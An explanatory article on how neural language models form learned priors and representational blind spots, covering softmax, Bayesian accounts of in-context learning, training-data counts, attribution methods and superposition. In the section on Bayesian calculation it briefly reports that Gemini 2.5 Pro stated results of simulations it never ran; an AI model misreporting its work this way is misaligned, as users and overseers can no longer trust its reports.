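# Learned priors and representational blind spots in neural language models

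## How a language model assigns probabilities, and what "prior" and "blind spot" mean

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do this with a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that use billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on enormous amounts of text sets the values of these weights. It leaves the model with expectations, for instance that "bread and" is usually followed by "butter". It also leaves gaps where the text contained too little about a subject, or where the network has no good way to store or use the information in it. Researchers often call the expectations "priors", and "blind spots" is a convenient name for the gaps, though each term covers several different things.

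### From a phrase to a set of probabilities

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) run the phrase "So long and thanks for" through a model. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words get one token each. Other languages need more tokens per word. In one of their German examples, twelve words become 27 tokens.

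The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer's list for a token is called a hidden state. Layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so by the last layer the hidden state for the word "for" reflects the whole phrase. A final matrix, the output layer, turns that hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the textbook's toy vocabulary of four words, "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5.

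Scores can be negative and don't sum to anything in particular. The softmax function fixes this by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

Here $u_w$ is the score of token *w*. For "all", $e^{1.2}$ is 3.32 and the four exponentials add up to 7.49, so the probability is 3.32/7.49, or 0.44. The other three words have probabilities of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the phrase and runs the computation again. If it picks "all", the next run gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

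A language model outputs only one number, a probability, for each possible next token. A high probability for "all" might reflect English grammar, the title of a Douglas Adams novel, or both, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, "all" has a surprisal of 0.82 and "that" has 2.53, while a token with probability 1 would have zero. Surprisals add up along a text, so "all the" has a total surprisal of 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08.

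Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the average surprisal of the tokens that really did come next in the training text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training text, $\theta$ the weights and $x_{1:k}$ the tokens so far. Suppose some context occurs 100 times, followed by "all" 70 times and by "the" 30 times. A model that splits its probability 0.7 to 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. An even split costs 0.69, and an overconfident 0.9 to 0.1 costs 0.76. Nothing beats the true shares, and this holds generally: Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, points out that if a network could represent any function whatever, the lowest possible loss would come from reproducing the training counts exactly. Real networks can't do that,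 and most long contexts occur only once anyway, so a useful model has to generalise.

This long first run of next-token prediction is called pretraining. Developers then adjust the same weights further in post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages: instruction tuning, on requests paired with good responses; preference alignment, on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better; and reinforcement learning, on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The probabilities a finished chatbot assigns depend on pretraining and all three post-training stages.

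### Three meanings of "prior"

In the sense most relevant to language models, a prior is what a model has learned from training to expect before it takes the details of the current input into account. A model always has some input, so measuring its prior requires a neutral one. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tried fifty prompts like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model they tested leaned towards heads. Nothing in the prompts favours heads, so the lean must come from training.

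Some papers also use "prior" for preferences that come from the network's design and training procedure, though "inductive bias" is a clearer name for these. Many different functions fit the same text about equally well, and the design affects which of them training produces. Izzo found an example in Pythia, a family of openly published research models. Their training text was split into windows of 2,048 tokens, and every prediction that counted towards the loss used the text from the start of a window. Strictly, the loss therefore rewarded matching the statistics of strings that open a window. Izzo compared the models' predictions with counts for strings at the start of a window, one token later and 1,024 tokens later, and the agreement was nearly identical in all three cases. The models had learned to treat a phrase much the same way wherever it appeared in the window, although the training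 setup did not require this.

*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction, listing the training task, the training text and the architecture as separate pressures on a model. Their effects are hard to separate in practice, since any expectation measured in a trained model results from all three together.

The word's original home is probability theory. Bayes' rule describes how to revise a belief in a hypothesis $\theta$ after seeing evidence $D$:

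$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ is the belief in hypothesis $\theta$ before seeing the evidence $D$, $p(D \mid \theta)$ is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the belief after seeing the evidence. Dividing by $p(D)$ makes the posteriors sum to one over all hypotheses.

Two people watch a coin land heads once and tails three times. One started with no opinion, treating every possible bias as equally likely, and should now put the chance of heads at 33%. The other started with a lean towards heads, as if they had already seen ten flips, seven of them heads, and should now put it at 57%. Both estimates follow the rule. After 100 flips with 25 heads, their estimates would be 25% and 29%, because enough evidence outweighs either starting point.

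In this calculation, someone specifies the prior explicitly. A language model has no explicit prior, and researchers still disagree about whether it behaves as if it had one.

### How far a model's use of context resembles Bayes' rule

The dispute concerns in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) begin *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* with a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, though nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples.

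Their explanation is that documents hang together. A short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that predicts such text well has to work out from the opening lines what sort of document it is in. Xie and colleagues call the hidden sort a concept, and write the model's prediction as an average over concepts:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

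As the number of examples in the prompt grows, the weight of the wrong concepts relative to the right one shrinks exponentially, until "name, then nationality" dominates the average. The prior here is how common each concept was among the training documents, so it is a prior in both the Bayesian and the learned sense.

Xie and colleagues proved this under idealised assumptions. They assumed that every document is generated by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each. They also assumed that the language model fits the distribution of these documents perfectly, and that the prompt's concept is one of those behind the training documents. Each example in the prompt must also carry more signal than the noise from unnatural joins, such as "German" followed directly by "Mahatma Gandhi". Small networks trained on synthetic text of this kind did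 learn in context. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the theorem does not extend to arbitrary prompts, and that it gives no reason to think that training itself is Bayesian updating of the weights.

The main challenge came from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant, as with patients in a drug trial. If the model generates a few extra patients and these are added to the prompt, its prediction for the next real patient should stay the same when averaged over many such generated sets, because made-up data contain no new information. In synthetic experiments with models including Llama 2 and GPT-4, the property held over short runs of generated data, but the predictions drifted over longer runs. Falck and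 colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

That seems right about exact Bayesian inference but too strong about approximate inference. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) treats sensitivity to order as a measurable increase in surprisal, and found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to one based only on the best-fitting frequencies. In the coin experiments of Gupta and colleagues, models shown a run of flips updated their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, though they started out biased towards heads and tended to discount older flips. Larger models do not avoid these kinds of errors. In the coin test of *BayesBench* (2026), smaller models often stayed too near the middle, while larger ones often moved towards certainty well before the flips justified it.

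Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models an invented protein-classification problem, stated the prior and all the relevant probabilities, and asked for the posterior. Models that answered immediately were far off after a few observations, while those that wrote out their reasoning first came close to the exact answer. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run, but it did well once it could execute code. So current models can carry out Bayes' rule as a calculation. This differs from the ability Xie and colleagues proposed, which concerns what the network does implicitly each time it predicts a token.

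### Concepts as directions

To say that a model lacks a concept, we need some idea of how it represents the concepts it has. The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Zhong (2026), in *Dictionary learning and SAE*, summarises as the claim that networks represent concepts as directions, or small bundles of directions, in the space of hidden states. Such a direction is called a feature.

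A hidden state with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents "is a musician". Multiplying it entry by entry with the hidden state (2, 1) and adding the products gives 2.0, so the concept is strongly present. With the hidden state (0.8, −0.6), the sum is zero, so the concept is absent. The output layer scores each token the same way, using one direction per token. A feature can therefore be strong in the middle of the network without changing the answer, if the later layers don't carry it into the scores.

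Networks can also hold more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* notes that this overlap makes features interfere with each other when they are active together. All this is still a hypothesis about how networks work, and finding the directions in a real model is difficult.

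### Four kinds of blind spot

A model can fail on a concept in at least four ways:

- The model never learned the concept. A model trained only on text from before 1900 has no transistor.
- The model stores the concept weakly, or tangled up with others. Two rare moths share nearly the same direction, and the model gives one the other's wingspan.
- The model stores the concept but has trouble expressing it. It can tell you where a band first played, yet can't name the band when you give it the venue.
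- The concept is available, and the prior overrides it. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 could fail at a counting task when the right answer was 29, a number far rarer in ordinary text than 30.

These failures are hard to study because different causes can produce the same wrong answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a model's softmax gives the highest probability to "the Stone Roses" instead of the correct answer, Oasis, there could be several explanations. Perhaps the training text never mentioned the gig, and the model fell back on another band from Manchester. Perhaps the text mentioned it once, and the trace is too faint to distinguish from those of other bands' early gigs. The model may reliably recall the fact when asked about Oasis but not when asked about the club.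 Or the user may have pasted in an article that names Oasis, but a stronger association outweighed it.

The fix depends on the cause. If the fact is absent, the model needs text that contains it. If a concept is weakly represented or overlaps with similar ones, the fix is probably more examples that distinguish it, or a larger network.

Extra training text may not help a model produce facts that it already stores but can't recall. Calderon and colleagues tested for such facts by giving models a Wikipedia passage cut off just before a fact. If a model could complete the passage with the fact, they counted it as stored, and then asked about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but often couldn't produce them when asked directly. Across the models tested, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of such cases. Wikipedia is widely used for pretraining,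 so the share of stored facts would presumably be lower for more obscure material. Because a long passage supplies many hints, the test is also better at distinguishing absent facts from stored ones than at distinguishing weakly stored facts from well-stored ones that are hard to recall.

When the prior overrides the input, the model has to give more weight to the prompt relative to its prior. Teaching it the fact again would not help, because the prompt already contains the information. McCoy and colleagues note that prompting a model to work step by step can raise accuracy substantially. The form of the evidence also matters. When Gupta and colleagues told models without instruction tuning how often a coin landed heads, the models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, regardless of the stated figure. Showing them as few as three sample flips reduced the error markedly, although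 even a hundred did not eliminate it.

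## How the training text sets the model's expectations

As we saw with the 70-to-30 example, a model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true shares. To see why this holds for any context, suppose a context $c$ occurs $N_c$ times, and token $t$ comes next on $N_{ct}$ of those occasions. Together they add this much to the total loss:

$$-\sum_t N_{ct} \log p(t \mid c)$$

Call the observed shares $q(t) = N_{ct}/N_c$. If a model predicts some other distribution $p$, its loss on this context goes up by

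$$N_c \sum_t q(t) \log \frac{q(t)}{p(t)} \;\ge\; N_c \sum_t q(t)\left(1 - \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\right) \;=\; N_c\Big(1 - \sum_t p(t)\Big) \;\ge\; 0$$

where the sums run over the tokens that came after $c$ at least once. The first step uses the fact that $-\log x$ is never smaller than $1 - x$, and the last holds because probabilities can't add up to more than one. Izzo calls the observed shares the empirical next-token distribution:

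$$p_{\text{emp}}(t \mid c) = \frac{\text{count}(c\,t)}{\text{count}(c)}$$

Take a training text of four sentences: "the cat sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the rug", "the dog sat on the mat" and "the cat slept". The formula gives these predictions:

| Context | Occurrences | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| the cat | 3 | sat 2/3, slept 1/3 |
| sat on the | 3 | mat 2/3, rug 1/3 |
| the cat sat on the | 2 | mat 1/2, rug 1/2 |
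| the dog sat on the | 1 | mat 1 |
| the hamster sat on the | 0 | undefined |

The formula gives "mat" a probability of 1 after a single sentence about a dog, and it yields zero divided by zero for a hamster because the text has no sentences about one. Both problems are very common in real text.

### How closely real models follow the counts

A table of every phrase in a large corpus would be too big to store. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what starts there. For the string "aabaca", the sorted list reads a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca. The four entries that begin with "a", one for each time it occurs, are next to each other, so a program can count them by finding only the first and last. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase this way takes less than 20 milliseconds.

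Izzo used this method to compare Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with counts from their training text, the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, books and computer code. The models had not been through post-training, which shifts a chatbot's probabilities. Nearly all contexts picked at random from the Pile would be long strings that occur only once, so Izzo sorted contexts into bins by length, from 1 to 64 tokens, and by frequency, from a single occurrence to over a million. He then drew the same number from each bin that had enough, for a total of 83,963 contexts.

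The measure of disagreement was total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t |p(t) - q(t)|$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. If a model gave "mat" 0.5, "rug" 0.3 and all other words together 0.2 after "sat on the", its distance from the counts in the table would be 0.2, meaning that a fifth of its probability would have to move to other words to match them.

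For 20% of the sample the distance was at most 0.0056, an almost exact match. Distances for the remaining contexts ranged up to 1, with a noticeable cluster near that maximum. Agreement generally improved with model size and further training, although the two largest models were initialised incorrectly, which makes the trend at the largest sizes harder to interpret. Because of how Izzo drew the sample, the shares of close and distant matches reflect the mix of bins and don't measure what fraction of ordinary text a model has memorised.

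### Why the other predictions deviate

Much of the disagreement comes from noise in the counts. In the tenth of the sample with the largest distances, the median context occurs twice in the Pile. The string "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so the counts give a probability of 1 to whatever came next. The 12-billion-weight model's prediction is about as uncertain as a choice among 470 equally likely tokens. This is surely a better forecast than the counts give, but its distance from them is 1.00. In the tenth with the smallest distances, the median context occurs about 22,000 times, and many of the examples are boilerplate. The string that separates a question from its answer, "A:" between line breaks, occurs 7.2 million times and almost always continues the same way.

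Training also involves chance, since the weights start at random values and the text arrives in random order. Izzo compared versions of Pythia that differed only in these respects. At 70 million weights, two runs were on average further from each other than from the counts. For the larger models in this comparison, the runs were closer to each other than to the counts, so chance can't explain the whole gap between the models and the counts. The limited width of the output layer explained little of the gap.

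Position in the training window made almost no difference, as we saw with the shifted counts. A bug could have caused that result, so Izzo trained a model for 1,000 steps on only two batches of text. Position did affect that model, and a shift of a single token widened the gap.

Context length mattered more. Predictions from one-token contexts mostly ended up a moderate distance from the counts, while those from 64-token contexts tended to match the counts either perfectly or hardly at all. This may be because very short contexts contribute little to the loss, since a 2,048-token window contains only one prediction made from a single token.

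The surprising failures were among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, where the counts are much more reliable. The more varied the continuations of such a context, the worse the largest model matched them, with a rank correlation of 0.81. For example, "private String" after an "@Expose" tag, a fragment of computer code, occurs 14,151 times, and the distance between the model's prediction and the counts is 0.79. The counts are about as spread out as 310 equally likely tokens, whereas the prediction is as spread out as 1,000.

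Among these frequent, varied contexts, the fit was better for longer ones. Izzo suspects that an inductive bias of the transformer, the network design behind Pythia and most current language models, may let it express a wider range of distributions when the input is longer. A simpler explanation may be that the model rarely had to predict from the fragment alone in training. It nearly always saw the fragment after a long stretch of the same file, which would have narrowed down the likely names. The counts pool every file in which the fragment occurs, so to match them the model has to average over all those files.

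### When the exact context never occurred

The longer a token sequence in new text is, the less likely it is to appear in the training text. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, checked Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile training corpus was complete. They found that 5% of the two-token sequences were missing from the Pile, compared with 98% of the ten-token sequences.

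The traditional remedy for a context that never occurred in the training text is backoff, which drops the earliest tokens until the remaining sequence did occur. "The hamster sat on the" shrinks to "sat on the", and "mat" gets a probability of 2/3. When Liu and colleagues applied backoff to new documents, the longest usable match was typically only six tokens, and the actual next token got a probability above one half in 47% of cases. Counting can therefore predict many tokens well, but it can't match a system that recognises a hamster as the sort of animal that might sit on a rug.

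Transformers seem to do something similar to backoff, with more flexibility about what they drop. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built rules that could keep each of the last seven tokens, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. For a story containing "Roxy loved to", the best rule replaced the name with a wildcard and so pooled everyone who "loved to" do something. Both the rule and the network predicted "play". The closest rule's top choice matched the network's 79% of the time on children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia, while plain backoff matched it 57% of the time on the stories. However, Nguyen picked the closest of 378 rules after seeing each prediction, which inflates the agreement. Nguyen presents the rules only as descriptions, and the method doesn't predict which rule will fit a new case.

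In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested models on sentences absent from their training data. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models assigned to individual words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close it is in meaning to the rest of the context. Predictions tracked the frequency of single words early in training, and of longer and longer sequences later.

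In the same study, Michaelov and colleagues trained three different network designs on the same text in the same order. From the 80th step onwards, the designs' predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93. So the text seems to matter far more than the choice among these designs, at least for small models early in training. But the three designs may share whatever inductive biases matter most.

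Correlations like these can't show which text a model learned from, so researchers remove some of the text and train again. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this with the unusual English construction in "a beautiful five days", where "a" goes with a plural. They trained small models on 100 million words, then tested whether the models preferred the correct form to four scrambled or incomplete versions. Accuracy was about 70%, compared with 6.25% for guessing, and was still 47% for models trained without any of the 2,448 detected examples. Models based only on counts of two- or four-token sequences scored zero.

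The remaining ability apparently came from related constructions, such as "a few days is all we need", because removing those as well made the unseen phrases less probable. In another version, Misra and Mahowald replaced each of the more than two thousand direct examples with an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days". The resulting models scored only 37% on that order and about 43% on the correct one, which they hadn't seen, so the rest of the English training text evidently influenced them more than the direct examples did.

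### Tracing an output to training text

Misra and Mahowald had to guess in advance which related constructions to remove from the training text. Several groups have tried to trace a model's output back to the training text behind it. Most leading developers keep their training text private, so this work relies on models whose training text is public.

The most direct approach is to search the training text for exact copies of a model's wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across 4.6 trillion training tokens in about 4.5 seconds. A user who sees the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open training documents with the same wording to help check it. However, a match doesn't show that the document caused the response.

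A model can also be confident in text that has no exact match in its training data. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) collected six-token stretches in which Pythia gave every token a probability of at least 0.9. They found only 41% of them in the Pile, Pythia's training data, with the share ranging by topic from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. The true share is probably higher, because the search software split text into tokens differently from Pythia and could miss copies.

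Searching by meaning finds paraphrases as well as exact matches. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched this way with text from the small SmolLM models and found resemblances over much longer stretches than word matching had shown. Text the models wrote without a prompt was closer to the training corpus than text they wrote to continue a given opening. When continuing an opening, the first SmolLM models produced text about as close to the corpus as new human writing is, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying.

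Influence functions aim at cause instead of resemblance. They estimate how the loss on an output $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ had been left out:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ gives how much the loss on the training example responds to a small change in each weight, and $\nabla L(z')$ does the same for the output. If the two point the same way, learning from $z$ also made $z'$ more likely. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. It is too large to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

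Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find text that teaches a grammatical rule without containing an example of it. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences of this kind and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test items than the random ones did, but they matched parts of the relevant grammatical pattern 4.7 times as often. This is probably the best evidence so far that models learn from structurally similar text when direct examples are missing.

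Facts are harder to trace to specific training sentences. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences that link the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with many that mention only one half. The accuracy of a model trained on Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so it could get most of its correct answers some other way, perhaps from related facts or a general lean towards common answers. They then tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences for the facts that did depend on them. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences under one method mentioned only one half. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which may rank highly because of how the method scores very short texts.

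Repeated text should produce a model's strongest expectations, but repetition makes them harder to trace to their source documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible. The attribution method TRAK recovered about 90% of these documents when each fact appeared in one, but less than 10% when each appeared in fifty. This is partly because the gradient of the loss for a token contains the factor $1 - p$, so a token that the model already predicts with 99% probability contributes very little, even if it states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, and scored each document only by its most influential tokens. Across several methods, these changes raised the share of correct documents recovered by 35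 to 72 percentage points.

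## Which concepts receive an internal representation

Training text mentions far more people, places, species and ideas than a hidden state has dimensions, so a language model has to make some of them share dimensions or leave some out. Sharing dimensions in this way, called superposition, lets the model represent more concepts but causes interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studies this trade-off in networks small enough to inspect completely.

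### A network with too few dimensions

Each of these networks receives a list $x$ of $n$ features, most of them usually zero, and compresses it into a hidden state $h$ with only $m$ numbers. It then tries to reconstruct the original list:

$$h = W^{\top}x, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

Row $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. The list $b$ contains an adjustable number for each feature, called its bias, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $y$ and $x$, with more weight on the more important features. In a language model, a feature's importance would be how much it helps to predict the next token.

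A network can ignore a feature, so that the feature's direction has a length near zero. It can also represent the feature with a direction that overlaps others, or give it a dimension of its own, at right angles to every other direction. In a network with five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features were present. When they were always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

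For a network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapt an older result that splits the loss into two parts:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \left(W_j \cdot W_i\right)^2$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, each weighted by its importance $I_i$. The second measures interference, which grows as the features' directions overlap. It is never worthwhile for this linear network to represent more features than it has dimensions.

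The ReLU changes this because it can erase negative interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three feature directions lie in a plane at angles of 120°, so any two have a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. If two features are equally present, each reads as half its true strength. If all three are equally present, their directions cancel out and the hidden state is zero, so no later layer could distinguish this input from an empty one.

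### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows exactly when sharing a hidden dimension helps. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, occur independently with frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$. The hidden state is a single number, and the biases are zero. Errors on the first feature have weight 1 in the loss, and errors on the second have weight $I$.

If the network ignores the second feature, with $W = (1, 0)$, it makes an error every time that feature occurs. The average loss is $I p_2$.

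The network can instead point the two features in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$:

| Features present | Hidden state | Reconstruction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| first only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| second only | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 + I |

Now it makes errors only when both features occur together, at an average cost of $p_1 p_2 (1 + I)$. Overlapping is cheaper than ignoring the second feature when

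$$p_1 p_2 (1 + I) < I p_2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_1 < \frac{I}{1 + I}$$

The frequency of the second feature, $p_2$, cancels out. If the two features are equally important, sharing is better than ignoring the second whenever the first occurs in fewer than half of inputs, whether the second occurs once in ten inputs or once in a million. A rarer second feature brings less benefit, but it also collides with the first less often, in the same proportion. So rarity alone does not cause a network to drop a feature.

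The third option is to give the dimension to the second feature and ignore the first, which gives a loss of $p_1$. This is best if the second feature is common and important enough. With $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.2$ and $I = 9$, the loss is 0.5, compared with 1.0 for overlapping the two features and 1.8 for ignoring the second.

Rarity does matter once storing a feature has a cost of its own. As an illustration, add a fixed cost $\lambda$ for each extra feature that the network stores. It should then keep the second feature only if

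$$p_2 > \frac{\lambda}{I - p_1(1 + I)}$$

With $I = 1$, $p_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the threshold is 0.001/0.8, or 0.00125, so the network would drop features that occur less often than about once in 800 inputs. These numbers are invented, and real training has no such fixed penalty, but it does work against rare features in other ways. Weight decay pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step. Rare facts also produce sparse, highly variable weight updates, as the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, while frequent facts produce steady ones.

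The example leaves out some possibilities. A network with adjustable biases could output the average value of a feature it ignores, which reduces the loss from $I p_2$ to $I p_2(1 - p_2)$, a very small reduction for rare features. A network can also represent both features in the same direction and reconstruct a blend of them. The researcher Tom McGrath described this "confused feature" regime in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. With equal importance, equal frequency $p$, and both weights set to $1/\sqrt{2}$, blending gives a loss of $p(1-p)$, which is lower than the $2p^2$ from opposite directions when $p$ is above one third. Such a network would indicate that one of two common features was present without distinguishing which.

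Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of importance and frequency in this two-feature setup. The outcome switched abruptly between the three options. They varied both features' frequencies together, so sharing appeared only when the features were rare enough that they were seldom active together. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

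### Missing features and blurred features

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the same kind of network on up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others. They used weight decay to control how many features the network kept, a role similar to that of $\lambda$ in the example above.

With strong weight decay, the networks represented only about as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the common ones. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition. The loss then depends on how much of the data consists of unrepresented features, which can be a lot. If there were 1,000 features with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, roughly like word frequencies in natural language, a network that represented only the top 100 would miss 31% of all feature occurrences.

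When weight decay was reversed to push every direction towards a length of one, the networks represented all the features, but with overlapping directions. This is strong superposition, in which the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap between directions is about $1/m$ for a network of width $m$, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss over a wide range of frequency distributions. The most frequent features had longer directions with small overlaps. The networks had room for roughly $m^2/2$ of these, far more than $m$. Rarer features had shorter directions that overlapped more, so a network in strong superposition can represent a rare feature but with more interference than a common one.

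In a wide network, the individual overlaps are small. A standard bound cited by Shi and colleagues implies that if 50,000 directions share 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least 0.015, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016. But if 100 unrelated features are active at equal strength, their combined interference with another feature is typically around $\sqrt{100/4096}$, or 0.16, which is tolerable for a strong signal but could swamp a weak one.

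Liu and colleagues then measured overlaps in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and each row of the output layer as its direction. The average squared overlap was again roughly $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91}$, close to the $1/m$ of their small networks. They concluded that these models are in strong superposition.

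That seems well supported for tokens, but the output layer has a row for every token by design, so these measurements can't show whether a concept without its own token, such as a species of moth, has a direction in the hidden states. Shi and colleagues also note that the match in exponents doesn't establish what causes the loss to fall with size throughout the network. Liu and colleagues don't know why the models reach strong superposition without the reversed weight decay that their small networks needed.

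If real models do treat concepts this way, some apparent gaps in their knowledge come from interference rather than a missing concept. Suppose the directions for two moths overlap by 0.9. A passage about the first moth then gives a reading of 1.0 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Unless later layers can use that small difference, the model will mix up the moths' wingspans, and its outputs would look much like those of a model that had never encountered the second moth.

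Interference can also mislead researchers who try to read features from a model's hidden state. In the two-feature example, the ReLU recovers each feature perfectly unless both are present. The best linear readout of the hidden state explains only half the variation in each feature when the two are equally common. If the first has a frequency of 0.1 and the second 0.01, it explains 10% of the variation in the second. As Shi and colleagues point out, a low score from a linear readout therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

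### Do individual neurons show superposition?

Much of the original case for superposition in real networks came from individual neurons, the units in a layer that respond more or less strongly to an input. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that the network had more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron had to represent several unrelated concepts.

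Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence was misread. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. In a companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found that neurons can be described concisely.

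Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, where earlier work had mostly studied what makes it respond. In a model from the Llama family, one neuron adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

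These findings weaken one of the main arguments for superposition, but they don't rule it out. Features can overlap in the hidden state even if each neuron's contribution is easy to describe. Conversely, neurons can respond to several features that don't overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular features whose directions lie halfway between two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. Researchers therefore need to measure neurons and overlaps separately, and these findings don't invalidate the overlaps Liu and colleagues found in output layers.

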